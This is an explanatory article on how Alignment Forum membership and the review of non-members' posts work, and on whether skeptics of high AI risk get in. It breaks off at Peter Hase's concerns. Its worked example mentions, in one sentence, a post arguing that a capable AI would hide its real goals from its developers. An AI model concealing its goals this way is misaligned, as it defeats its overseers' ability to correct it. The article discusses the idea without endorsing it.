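# Who receives Alignment Forum membership, and whether skeptics of high AI risk are among them

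## What the Alignment Forum is and who counts as a skeptic

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended, rather than a proxy that only looked like those goals during development. Researchers who work on it worry most about future systems more capable than people, because such a mistake in one of those systems might be impossible to undo.

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where people publish and discuss research on AI alignment. Anyone can read it, but only invited members can post and comment without review. Academics and other outside researchers have complained that this shuts them out. Who the members are also comes up in a broader argument about whether alignment researchers hear from people who doubt that AI is as dangerous as most of the field believes.

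### From a decision-theory mailing list to the Forum

The Forum grew out of a smaller and much narrower site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe advanced AI, opened that site to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Patrick LaVictoire wrote in the site's welcome post, *Welcome new contributors*, that many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) or from the group blog LessWrong.

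LaVictoire limited the site to problems on MIRI's technical agenda and closely related ones, and the moderators might close discussions that strayed. His list of off-topic subjects included general machine learning, philosophy of mind, futurism and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), except where a post applied them directly to an agenda problem. The predecessor was therefore not a place to argue about whether an AI catastrophe was likely.

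On 10 July 2018 Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team posted *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. He wrote that MIRI's site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to get into, and that it served only one school of alignment research when people from different schools needed to talk to each other. He also thought a "semi-private forum" would best meet some of the research community's needs. During the beta, a few administrators handed out the invitations.

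The Alignment Forum fully launched on 29 October 2018. Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) that the new site would replace MIRI's and import all of its content. He presented the design as an attempt to give established researchers a space for high-level discussion among themselves while still letting newcomers follow along, take part and get noticed.

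### One database, two sites

Newcomers were to do this on LessWrong, an open discussion site about reasoning, decision-making and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The LessWrong team built the Forum and still runs it. The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021 says that the two sites share a codebase and a database. One account works on both, though an account alone does not let its owner post to the Forum without review. Every new post or comment on the Forum automatically appears on LessWrong.

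A LessWrong post or comment reaches the Forum only if a member or an administrator moves it there, which is called promotion. The Forum's content is a subset of LessWrong's.

Someone who reads a Forum post on LessWrong sees everyone's comments, while someone who reads it on the Forum sees only the comments that belong to the Forum. When an administrator turns down a non-member's submission, it stays up on LessWrong, where members often read it. The author doesn't get the Forum's label or a place in its listings, which may matter a good deal for a career or for citations.

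Each site also has its own karma, the running total of votes that readers give to a person's posts and comments. Arnold wanted a separate Forum karma so that it would more closely reflect what technical researchers thought of a piece. One LessWrong user objected under the beta announcement that this made "status stratification" on the site even more explicit, since only people whom moderators had approved would get the special tags and votes, and asked the team to at least hide the difference.

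### The founders' premise

When the team launched the Forum, it said its first priority was preventing catastrophe from unaligned AI. Three years later, the *Welcome & FAQ!* said the Forum exists mainly because powerful AI systems, if misaligned, may be a greater danger to civilization than anything before them. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind both sites, has since helped MIRI launch the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

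Whether the Forum includes dissenters matters more than it would at most research venues, because the size of the problem is one of the main things in dispute in alignment. The Forum's team hopes it will be the field's "archive and library". If people who think the risk is small rarely get in, or rarely try, a reader of that archive could mistake agreement among contributors for agreement among everyone who has studied the question.

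But the premise is weaker than it might sound. The team wrote "may" and added that nobody knows how hard the problem is, or at least that researchers disagree about it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few percent can still accept the whole premise.

### Inside optimists and outside critics

A skeptic of high AI risk, or "skeptic" for short, is someone who has argued in public that catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely, or that the main arguments for expecting it fail. Private doubts are excluded because no one could check them against a list of members. The label is meant to be neutral and does not imply that skepticism is a problem to be fixed. Not everyone uses it this way. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classified the varieties of doubt, drew parallels with other kinds of scientific skepticism and suggested ways to reduce it among AI researchers.

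Two quite different sorts of people fit the definition.

Inside optimists work on AI safety or alignment and take part in its debates. They typically argue that the problem is turning out easier than the field feared, because models trained on human writing absorb many human values and because AI improves gradually enough for developers to catch and correct their mistakes. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay "AI is easy to control" is perhaps the clearest statement of this position. According to Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, which they see as worth considering but not the world's dominant risk. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic but welcomed the essay as substantive.

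Outside critics work in other fields or other parts of AI and mostly argue elsewhere, in newspapers, at conferences and on social media. They typically argue that talk of extinction rests on speculation about systems nobody has built, and that it draws attention away from harm that AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is a philosophical analysis of three such arguments from the popular media. Its examples include the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who questioned at a 2023 conference how much serious attention these worries deserve, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. According to the same analysis, academic philosophers have paid this criticism much less attention than the press has.

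The two groups need separate counts because the Forum publishes a particular kind of work, and usually only inside optimists do it. During the beta, the team polled 34 early users on how often they wanted to see various types of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning work on alignment 4.2. Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI averaged 3.3, and ordinary forecasting of when general AI will arrive only 2.2. An inside optimist's technical paper fits the highest-rated categories, while an outside critic's op-ed would probably fit one of the lowest, if any. But high-quality discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, so these users did want to see arguments about premises, at least from people who knew the research. The poll is also small and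 old, and it measured what users wanted to read, not who was admitted.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and tended to be less familiar with alignment research. Those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and they knew the alignment literature better. One test of familiarity was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Although this is one of the field's most basic concepts, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard the name.

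Answers differed widely by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27 on the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, industry researchers and engineers 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers' average deserves little weight, because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship program, and there were apparently only seven of them (every average Field printed for the group is a multiple of one-seventh). It is plausible that safety researchers disagree more with the statement, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

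Most of the doubters Field surveyed would not count as skeptics in the sense above, because they answered a survey question but did not publish an argument. The link between doubt and unfamiliarity also does not apply to inside optimists, who have read the literature and disagree with parts of it.

The word "unlikely" makes the definition imprecise. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It can be just as hard to say whether a particular person is a skeptic. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8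 percent. That is a large move toward optimism by the alignment field's standards, but Transformer pointed out that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would exceed some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an easier case. He told Transformer that he left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, as he expects current methods to be enough. Other researchers in the same article accept some of his reasons but reject his conclusion. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said that the field is still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman yet. We should expect inside optimists on the Forum to disagree with their colleagues in this way, about whether today's success will continue as models improve. Outside critics would more often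 dispute that the question is worth asking.

### Having a post on the Forum is not being a member

A great many people have written things that appear on the Forum without ever having been members of it. In August 2021 the team counted several hundred contributors, who had produced roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments between them, and put the number of members at 50 to 100. "Several hundred" is vague, but if it means at least 300, then two thirds or more of the contributors were not members at that point. (The team had given the same range for the membership at launch in 2018, so either the group barely grew in three years or nobody revised the sentence. The Forum still displays the 2021 text, although readers have complained that part of it, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, is out of date.)

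A member, then, is a person who can post and comment on the Forum without review and can promote other people's work to it. A non-member author is anyone else whose writing appears there. Such writing can arrive by several routes:

- A member or an administrator promotes something the author wrote on LessWrong.
- The author submits a piece to the Forum directly and an administrator accepts it from the review queue, which the team introduced in August 2021.
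- The piece came over in bulk. The team copied some LessWrong posts across to start the beta, and later imported the whole of MIRI's older forum, so a few authors were on the Forum before it had properly opened.

Forum karma and replies under one's own post are also unreliable signs of membership, because they prove only that the user has had something promoted to the Forum. Under the rules of the beta, a LessWrong user whose comment an administrator had tagged for the Forum could vote on Forum comments and begin to collect Forum karma without gaining the right to post. According to the *Welcome & FAQ!*, authors whose work has been promoted can also reply directly on the Forum when people discuss it.

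Nora Belrose, one of the two skeptics Byrnes was answering in his post on "AI is easy to control", is among the commenters on the Forum's page for that post. The Forum may therefore have had at least one prominent skeptic as a member in December 2023, but her comment doesn't prove it. The comment would look the same on that page if she had written it on LessWrong and a member had promoted it.

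## The written rules for membership

The Forum's team has set out its membership rules three times: when the beta opened in July 2018, at the launch that October, and in August 2021. It explained what a candidate needs to have done only in the 2021 version. None of the three texts mentions a candidate's opinion of how dangerous AI is, so any bias against skeptics would have to come from how people apply the rules.

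### From the beta to the 2021 FAQ

In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, Arnold gave no criteria for invitations and wrote that the team was still discussing how to choose whom to invite after the beta. Invited people could post and comment, but only an administrator could promote a LessWrong comment.

By the time Habryka announced the full launch, ordinary members could also promote other people's work, which made membership considerably more valuable. The team expected the membership to grow "rarely and slowly". Still, this version of the rules is the most welcoming to outsiders. The team put a small application form on the site and suggested it in particular to regular LessWrong contributors with good work to show and to full-time researchers in adjacent fields who wanted to join the discussion.

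By August 2021, *Welcome & FAQ!* limited direct participation to "deeply established researchers in the field" and said that the team heavily vets members and submissions. It no longer invited researchers in adjacent fields, and it told people who wanted to join to publish on LessWrong. The same revision introduced the review queue, which made it easier to get a piece onto the Forum, although the team described membership as very hard to get.

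The application form still existed in 2021, but by then its text mostly discouraged people from applying. Peter Hase, a doctoral student who had applied three times, complained that year in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, and an administrator quoted the form in reply. According to this text, the Forum accepts very few new members, and applicants should normally post on LessWrong instead. They could still send links to their technical alignment work, which the administrators would consider in later rounds of invitations. The administrator thought "information submission" might be a better name than "application".

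The team's description of the members barely changed between 2018 and 2021. In both years, the team described them as researchers at MIRI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, plus those researchers' collaborators. The 2021 version added only the Alignment Research Center. Both lists end with "and others", so neither is a complete record of where members work.

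### What a member can do

Members can post without review, promote other people's work, and vote with Forum karma. LessWrong users who have had something promoted, even a single comment, can also vote with Forum karma. The team kept this middle group after the beta.

| | LessWrong user with nothing promoted | LessWrong user with something promoted | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and comment on the Forum without review | No | Only in discussions of their own promoted work | Yes |
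| Earn Forum karma and vote with it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promote other people's work | No | No | Yes |

A skeptic could therefore have some influence over which posts score well on the Forum without ever having been invited.

Forum karma doesn't show who is a member, even though the team described it in *Welcome & FAQ!* as "specific to AI Alignment Forum members". At launch, there was a clearer sign, because a LessWrong user who logged in to the Forum without being a member would see "not a member" in the top right corner. But presumably only the account's owner sees that, so other people can't use it to check who is a member.

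The team says the bar is so high mainly because members can promote posts and comments. The administrator who answered Hase compared a member to a curator rather than an author. This surprised one member, who had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and who did not think of curation as something members do. The administrator agreed that a few people do almost all of the curation, but replied that the bar still has to reflect what any member could do.

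I'd have to be wrong about human nature for that to be a bad reason to vet curators.

It is a weaker reason for requiring the same trust of people who only want to post, since the team could in principle grant one power without the other. The team justifies the posting requirement separately, saying it wants a higher standard of content than LessWrong has.

### What a candidate needs

According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the best way to become a member is to publish a lot of very good alignment work on LessWrong and take part in the discussions there. The administrators watch both sites, and it is "quite possible" that they will offer membership to a person whose contributions keep getting promoted.

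The team wrote that an offer of membership is likely only after "multiple existing Alignment Forum members are excited to see your work". Excellent professional work on alignment does not by itself qualify someone. Candidates must also have earned the existing members' trust, because members can promote content.

The team doesn't specify how many promoted posts make a record, how many members count as "multiple", or how much Forum karma would help. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the administrator said more bluntly that the team basically never invites anyone unless it has a lot of trust in them and they have a long track record of contributions "that we think are good". Hase replied that this was clearer and stricter than anything on the form.

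A commenter who had helped design the Forum partly defended the vagueness, arguing that a very high standard ends up opaque and unpredictable because it is hard to know who is suitable. The designers had hoped to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, with non-members happily posting on LessWrong and having their work promoted. The commenter conceded that this was not working well.

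An administrator had given a more practical account in 2019, while preparing to take over the job of adding members. He expected mostly to read a person's comments on Forum posts and ask himself whether he would reliably promote comments like those. He described three routes in:

- The person writes good comments on LessWrong, and they get promoted to the Forum.
- He recognizes the person's name from alignment work and thinks the work is good.
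- The person comes to an event whose attendees the administrators think should get membership.

Only the first of these is in the 2021 FAQ. The second could help an established academic who has never used LessWrong, if the administrator has come across their work and likes it. The third depends on who gets into the event. The administrator had recently approved three or four people from the backlog of old applications, ahead of a blogging day at MIRI's summer fellows program. Participants in the program had also filled the new site with posts on the day Arnold announced the beta.

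Applications sometimes succeeded, at least in 2019, but the people who got in could not necessarily explain why. One newly approved member asked the administrator why he had been chosen, because others had been asking him how to get in. The administrator found it hard to say which comments he would consider insightful.

### Who decides

At launch, the team planned to share decisions about membership with a moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. It wanted these moderators to be able to invite people because it thought they would know the field and their own colleagues much better than the site's designers did. The team promised to add the moderators' names once it had confirmed them. The launch text still lists no names and describes the conversations about moderators as under way. The plan may have gone ahead without anyone updating the page, but the 2021 FAQ doesn't mention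 these moderators either.

In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team wrote that an independent board oversees "major decisions concerning the Forum". The board consists of representatives of major alignment organizations and some independent members. The team didn't name any of them, and there seems to be no public list of who has served. Individual invitations are probably too minor for the board to consider. It would also be an odd safeguard against a shared bias about risk, since most of its seats would go to the same kind of organization that supplies the Forum's members.

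In practice, a few administrators from the LessWrong team seem to decide who becomes a member. The administrator who described the three routes also said that the Forum had been through a transition period when no one was actively promoting content or adding members. Someone who applied then could have gone without an answer for reasons unrelated to their views or the quality of their work.

### How many members there are

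The only published figure is still "about 50-100 members", given in both 2018 and 2021. The range is so wide that membership could almost have doubled between those dates and stayed within it. The figure is close to useless as a count of today's members.

In the 2018 text, the team also used "50-100" for the number of people working in the field, so at launch it apparently saw the membership and the field as about the same size. The one firmer number from that time is consistent with this range, as 34 early users, all invited to the beta, answered the team's poll. The field has grown a great deal since then. Unless the membership has grown at the same rate, it now includes a much smaller share of alignment researchers than it did in 2018, and its members' views are a poorer guide to those of the whole field.

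Recent statements about the Forum concern its purpose and survival rather than its size. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure listed the Forum among its projects and repeated an assessment from the year before. The goal had been to make alignment a field that people could learn by reading online instead of through private conversations with a few researchers, and Lightcone thought it had largely achieved this. That assessment is about readers, and a site can teach newcomers very well while admitting hardly any of them as members.

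According to the same post, Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations on one platform alone, just above that amount. Earlier, a member of the LessWrong team had written that the Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that the team might rename it, start a broader forum, or close it and let others fill the gap.

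### Whether the criteria work against skeptics

An alignment researcher who is optimistic about AI risk and has a long run of good papers meets the written criteria as well as anyone else. The approval requirement could still work against skeptics. Members have to be excited by a candidate's work, and administrators have to think it is good, but people tend to find work more convincing when they share its assumptions. A membership that began with mostly worried researchers could therefore keep selecting worried researchers without anyone intending it.

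Some evidence suggests a similar bias, although it concerns a research topic rather than an opinion about risk. The administrator who answered Hase admitted that the team might have "a particular blindspot" about transparency work, which tries to find out how neural networks work internally. Researchers can publish such work in ordinary computer science venues, so the administrator hadn't seen much of it. The administrator had recently come to think the topic more important and expected that the policy might change as a result. If one person's sense of what matters can change the standard for a whole type of research, it could presumably do the same for research that starts from optimistic premises. In the team's favor, the administrator volunteered the problem and wanted to fix it.

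Disagreement can also be mistaken for incompetence, because a reader who finds the standard arguments for AI risk persuasive will sometimes struggle to tell whether an author has misunderstood them or has understood and rejected them. In a discussion on LessWrong, one user explained a vote by saying that a post was bad, that its author didn't seem to understand the arguments for AI risk, and that it was tiresome to keep rearguing them with people who hadn't read the basic material. The post may well have been bad, and the vote wasn't about membership, so the example shows only how such a mistake could happen.

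However, the rule requires several excited members rather than a majority. If even a handful of members are optimists, they could supply the enthusiasm that another optimist needs. Members can also be excited by work they disagree with, and a good researcher may be glad to see a strong argument against their own position.

The required long record of contributions to alignment research is a much bigger obstacle for outside critics. Someone who thinks the field's central question is a distraction has little reason to spend years working on it, and even less reason to do so on LessWrong. Like the rules of most specialist venues, the rule selects for topic and commitment rather than opinion. But people who commit to a problem tend to believe it is serious, so even a fair application of the criteria would produce a membership more worried about AI risk than AI researchers in general.

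Testing for a bias beyond that would require comparing candidates whose work was equally good but whose views on risk differed. Hase suggested that the team publish acceptance rates or examples of successful track records, which would have been a start. The FAQ published a few months later contains neither.

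## How posts and comments by non-members are approved

Suppose a machine learning researcher who isn't a member reads a Forum post arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would hide its real goals from its developers. She thinks the argument fails and writes a comment explaining why. Whether Forum readers see her comment depends partly on which of the two sites she posts it on and partly on who happens to be reading that week.

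### Posting on LessWrong

She can comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, where readers can vote on her comment and reply to it. Alignment Forum readers don't see it yet.

She now depends on members who read LessWrong, since any one of them can promote the comment. A member can also promote it without really deciding to, by writing a Forum reply to it, because the software then moves the comment to the Forum along with the reply. In October 2019 an administrator guessed that most promoted comments were promoted because someone wanted to answer them.

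This is better for skeptics than it might sound, because a member who thinks a skeptic's comment is badly wrong and wants to argue with it on the Forum has to move the comment there too. The comments least likely to be moved are the ones nobody answers.

In the 2021 discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that relevant, high-quality comments usually reached the Forum within a day. An author who had waited a day could ask through the site's chat button and get a clear answer within another 24 hours. The administrator said that only one or two people a month did so, and that ten times as many would be easy to handle.

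It seems more likely that few authors knew than that few cared. Someone who had been using the Forum for a while wrote in the same discussion that they hadn't known comments were regularly promoted from LessWrong. A researcher visiting for the first time would have been even less likely to work it out.

### Submitting to the review queue

Until August 2021, non-members could not comment on the Forum itself. For a time, the site mistakenly showed a comment box to visitors who hadn't logged in. If a non-member wrote a comment and tried to submit it, the site asked them to log in and then removed the box, with no obvious way to recover the text. The administrator called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. Steven Byrnes planned to end some of his Forum posts with a link to the LessWrong version so that non-members could reply there.

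The team introduced the review queue after that year's dispute over a refused application. The AI Alignment Forum now shows non-members a notice explaining the process, and Bloom, in *AF Non Member Submission Success*, supplies the message they see afterwards. The researcher's comment should go through these steps:

1. She submits it on the Forum, and it appears on LessWrong at once. Anyone can answer it there, and she can edit it there.
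2. It enters the review queue. She can see it among the pending submissions on her profile page.
3. An administrator accepts or rejects it within three days. The reaction on LessWrong helps the administrator decide, and if several members are already discussing the comment, it will probably get in.
4. If the administrator rejects it, she gets an explanation of at least one sentence, and the comment stays on LessWrong.

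For a post that is already on LessWrong, the team asks the author to get in touch by chat or email instead.

The team had doubts about having a queue at all. Earlier in 2021 the administrator estimated that giving feedback on every piece of content would take two or three people working full time, and worried that authors would spend dozens of hours on a post and only then learn that the Forum didn't want it. Immediate publication on LessWrong partly solves this, because rejected authors still get some readers. The one-sentence minimum reduces the work of giving feedback, although someone still has to read everything.

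One commenter suggested letting members review the queue, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow, because this would be faster and easier to scale. The administrator preferred to have the team do it for a while, to learn what went wrong, and consider volunteers later. Under the 2021 FAQ, administrators still make the decision.

It's unclear how many outsiders know about the queue. A reader of *Welcome & FAQ!* asked the team to announce it in the title, and the team agreed that this was worth the extra words. A LessWrong user still complained later about not being allowed to post on the Forum, when non-members could already submit posts for approval.

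### Who could promote what

The rules for posts used to be much stricter than the rules for comments. In October 2019 an administrator explained that any member could move a comment to the Forum, but only eight people could move a post by a non-member. They were Scott Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, Oliver Habryka, Abram Demski, Ben Pace, and the users Vaniver, Vika and ricraz. Other members could suggest posts. Vaniver usually handled the suggestions and had the final say on everything moved to the Forum.

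The list included website staff and working alignment researchers, such as Garrabrant and Demski, who were at MIRI. So the team may have carried out part of its launch plan to share control with alignment organizations, at least over promotion.

In the 2021 FAQ, the team wrote more broadly that members can promote any comment or post on LessWrong, without mentioning a smaller group for posts. The team may have let all members promote posts by then, or it may have simplified the rule for newcomers. A remark by one member in 2021 supports the first explanation. The member sometimes pressed a "suggest for AF" button on other people's posts when not confident enough "to make a unilateral decision", which implies that the member could have moved those posts alone.

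The change may have made little difference in practice. A few members do almost all the promoting, so an outside researcher still depends on their attention.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

The 2019 explanation was a reply to a non-member author who was confused about which posts had been promoted to the Forum. One of the author's posts, a comparison of decision theories, had been promoted, but the author thought three others were more relevant, including one about deliberation and a question about coordination on AI projects. The author asked whether every moderator had read those posts and turned them down, or whether the posts had more or less been overlooked.

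An administrator answered that the second was more likely. Another person who could promote posts admitted to doing so "pretty haphazardly" and wasn't sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before it was published.

If administrators mostly promote posts they already know about, authors who move in the same circles have an advantage, even when nobody is judging their opinions. That would be more worrying than the haphazardness. A critic outside those circles would rarely have this advantage, but an optimist who shares drafts with colleagues at an alignment organization might have it as often as anyone else.

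An author can learn little from silence if administrators don't read every post. Suppose, for illustration, that they would promote 80 percent of the suitable posts they read and 10 percent of the unsuitable ones. If they read everything, 20 percent of suitable posts and 90 percent of unsuitable ones stay off the Forum, so silence is fairly strong evidence that a post was unsuitable. If they read only half of all posts, 60 percent of suitable posts and 95 percent of unsuitable ones stay off, so silence is only about 1.6 times as likely for an unsuitable post as for a suitable one.

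People studying the Forum from outside also can't tell whether a skeptical post that stayed on LessWrong was rejected, and quite possibly no administrator ever considered it. The review queue removes most of this ambiguity for people who use it, as long as the administrators answer as promised, but an author who only posts on LessWrong still has to ask.

In 2019, the author also raised the opposite problem and asked the team to undo all the promotions unless it could explain them or give the author more control. The author worried that visitors to their Forum profile would see an odd selection of their work and might draw conclusions from it. A non-member skeptic's profile has the same weakness, since it consists largely of whatever members wanted to discuss.

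### LessWrong's screening of new users

The researcher's comment has to appear on LessWrong before any member can promote it. According to *LW moderation* (2023), moderators for years approved nearly anything that was earnest or reasonably well written. They often approved even comments they thought were bad, then voted them down.

In the spring of 2023, when large numbers of new users arrived to talk about AI, the LessWrong team announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, including that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. A moderator commented on the post that posts about AI would face much higher scrutiny than most, simply because there were so many.

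The moderator also advised people whose posts about AI had fallen short to read background material for about 16 hours, spend about four hours thinking seriously about one unanswered question, and then write up the result. The moderator was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

The moderator's draft list of common failures included posts arguing that AI risk is a silly concern, which had become frequent after Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article in TIME. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme claim, but LessWrong users had heard it many times. In the moderator's view, people writing such posts could post elsewhere or engage with the actual arguments. But the moderator would be "fairly excited" to see someone take apart individual claims in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect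 catastrophe.

In the same list, the moderator criticized posts arguing that alignment is doomed, finding them poorly argued but not strongly disagreeing with them. So this wasn't a rule against optimism. In a draft FAQ for rejected authors, the team also promised that it tries hard not to reject things merely because it disagrees.

Still, the burden probably falls more heavily on skeptics. Someone who accepts the standard arguments can build on them without defending them, while someone who rejects them must first show familiarity with each one. Optimists within the field can usually do this easily, but an outside critic who considers the whole literature speculative would have to spend days reading it before being allowed to say so. The team acknowledged that there is "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". One commenter asked it to make clear that newcomers may challenge basic assumptions,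 as long as they don't repeat objections that have been answered many times on the site.

A LessWrong moderator also proposed limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week. This could matter as much to our researcher as the initial check, because if three members replied to her on the same afternoon, she would need three days to answer them.

Soon afterwards the team began publishing rejected first submissions in LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section*, a public log that usually gives a reason for each rejection. Standard reasons include low-quality or introductory material about AI and failure to address earlier discussion of the topic. Readers can therefore check whether the moderators reject skeptical posts too readily. The Forum's review queue seems to have no similar log.

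LessWrong reviews a new user's first post or comment before showing it to anyone. This casts doubt on the Forum's notice for non-members, which still guarantees that a submission will appear on LessWrong immediately, whatever the Forum decides. If the researcher has never used either site, her comment presumably has to wait for both decisions. In 2023, the team listed the overlap between moderating LessWrong and moderating the Forum among its open questions.

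### Text written with AI

Since then, the most important changes to the screening have concerned text written by large language models (LLMs). LessWrong adopted its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* on 24 March 2025. *LLM acceptable use policy*, an earlier proposal for similar rules on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, records that date. The policy barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text in their submissions. Established users had more freedom, though the site discouraged lightly edited AI output.

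By 2026 LessWrong had tightened the rules for established users too. They must put AI-generated text in marked blocks, and software rejects their posts if too much of the text outside them looks AI-generated. They may use a language model for light editing, but not to rewrite several sentences in a row. Authors who have used more help than that and stand behind every word can ask the moderators for permission before publishing.

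These rules don't concern opinions about risk, but they could still keep out some outside researchers. An academic who writes in a second language and has a model rewrite whole paragraphs may think this is normal and may never have heard of the policy. In *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer describes studying the moderators' notes on rejected posts to learn the site's norms, and being surprised by how many had been rejected as suspected AI writing.

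### What a non-member loses

The most obvious disadvantage for the researcher is delay. A member's comment appears on the Forum immediately, while she may have to wait three days, by which time the discussion may be over. The queue could be slower than the older route if good comments on LessWrong really are promoted within a day, but with the queue she is promised an answer.

Her comment is also less visible in the meantime, but only to people who read the Forum and not LessWrong. Many alignment researchers read both. One commenter thought the bar for submitting to the Forum was so high that LessWrong had become "the actual alignmentforum". If so, a skeptic whose work stays on LessWrong loses fewer readers than one would expect from the rules. An unknown author loses more readers with a long post, because LessWrong publishes a lot and its readers have complained that decent posts about AI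 go unnoticed.

The effect of the Forum's label on standing is harder to measure. Apart from helping an author toward membership, the label might matter if people who survey the field used it to decide which work is relevant. Kirchner and colleagues may have done so in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a data-driven survey of the alignment literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that they found five clusters of work, which differ by subject, such as value alignment and AI governance. Its summary doesn't mention Forum publication as a marker of relevance, so it doesn't settle whether they used it as one.

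### Whether the queue works as promised

The team seems never to have published how many submissions the review queue receives or what share it accepts, and there seems to be no public evidence of how often authors get a decision within three days. In the 2021 draft proposal for the queue, the administrator promised a review within three *business* days. The team dropped the word "business" from the final version, so the three days include weekends.

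The closest figure to an acceptance rate comes from LessWrong. In 2023, a couple of weeks after the moderators began checking every new comment, one of them estimated that they were rejecting about nine a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard. That implies an acceptance rate of roughly 20 percent, but the estimate is informal, based on a short period, and covers comments on every subject. A researcher with a careful objection to a technical post probably had much better odds, though nobody has published figures to confirm this.

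## A refused application and the moderators' defense

The review queue grew out of a complaint by Peter Hase, a doctoral student working on interpretability (also called transparency research). He had applied for Forum membership three times and never got a direct reply. He described this on 4 June 2021 in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, which he published on LessWrong because he couldn't post on the Forum. His seems to be the best-documented refusal, since both sides explained themselves at length in the comments.

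The administrator who answered him, Oliver Habryka, had announced the Forum's launch in 2018. LessWrong's collection of the exchange, *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, lists three answers under Habryka's name, including the one with the refusal. The long opening answer is almost certainly his too, because in the refusal he refers back to one of its points as his own.

### Three applications

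In August 2020 Hase started writing a survey of recent interpretability research, and Owen Shen, who was already a member, joined him. Hase applied for membership twice that year through the form on the site. He added details about his research and his PhD the second time, but got no reply to either application.

In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested that they publish the survey on LessWrong and let the moderators promote it. They declined, since Shen could post it on the Forum from his own account. Between then and April, Hase applied again, explaining the collaboration and trying to make clear that he wouldn't fill the Forum with poor work. Nobody replied. The week before the survey was due to appear, Shen asked the moderator again, and Hase learned that people mostly become members by posting on LessWrong until the team decides to promote them. He estimated that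 this was about six months after his first application.

Shen posted the survey, "Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers". The moderators were willing to list Hase as a co-author and offered to promote any comments he made on the LessWrong copy. But he couldn't reply on the Forum to people discussing his work, because the software gave that right only to a post's main author, so Shen handled the comments and corrections. Habryka called the restriction a bug and promised to fix it that night.

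A week or two after the survey came out, Hase had Shen ask whether it had changed anything. A moderator answered that the team would not make him a member and that his posts would do just as well on LessWrong. Shen then learned that nobody was currently responsible for adding members. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and offered to ask the team. Soon afterward, the moderator wrote back that they were too busy for the next few weeks and that Shen should try someone else, but Hase wrote his post instead.

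In the comments, Hase asked whether his record met the standard. Habryka replied that the team had considered it and decided that it didn't at the moment, although he thought the survey was great. To change the decision, the team would want either more highly relevant papers or excellent references, and it would probably ask other researchers whether they had found Hase's work valuable.

Some of the delay arose because Shen had been writing to Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, on Facebook Messenger. Habryka thought Pace had taken the messages for a chat among friends, and Pace was busy with other projects both times. A message sent through the site's chat button would have reached an administrator who dealt with the Forum. Shen had used the button about three years earlier but had since turned it off and forgotten it existed.

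Habryka accepted that this was mostly a failure of the team's process. But that failure explains only why Shen had trouble getting an answer. Hase applied three times through the official form, and the team left those applications unanswered by design. It invited people on its own initiative and consulted applications only when it was inviting someone.

Hase could have known the usual route to membership before April, when he says he learned the criteria, because the form already pointed applicants to LessWrong. He still had no way to know how strong his record had to be or that he shouldn't expect a reply.

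### Hase's four concerns

Hase wrote that the episode hadn't troubled him much personally, but he had four concerns about its implications for the field.

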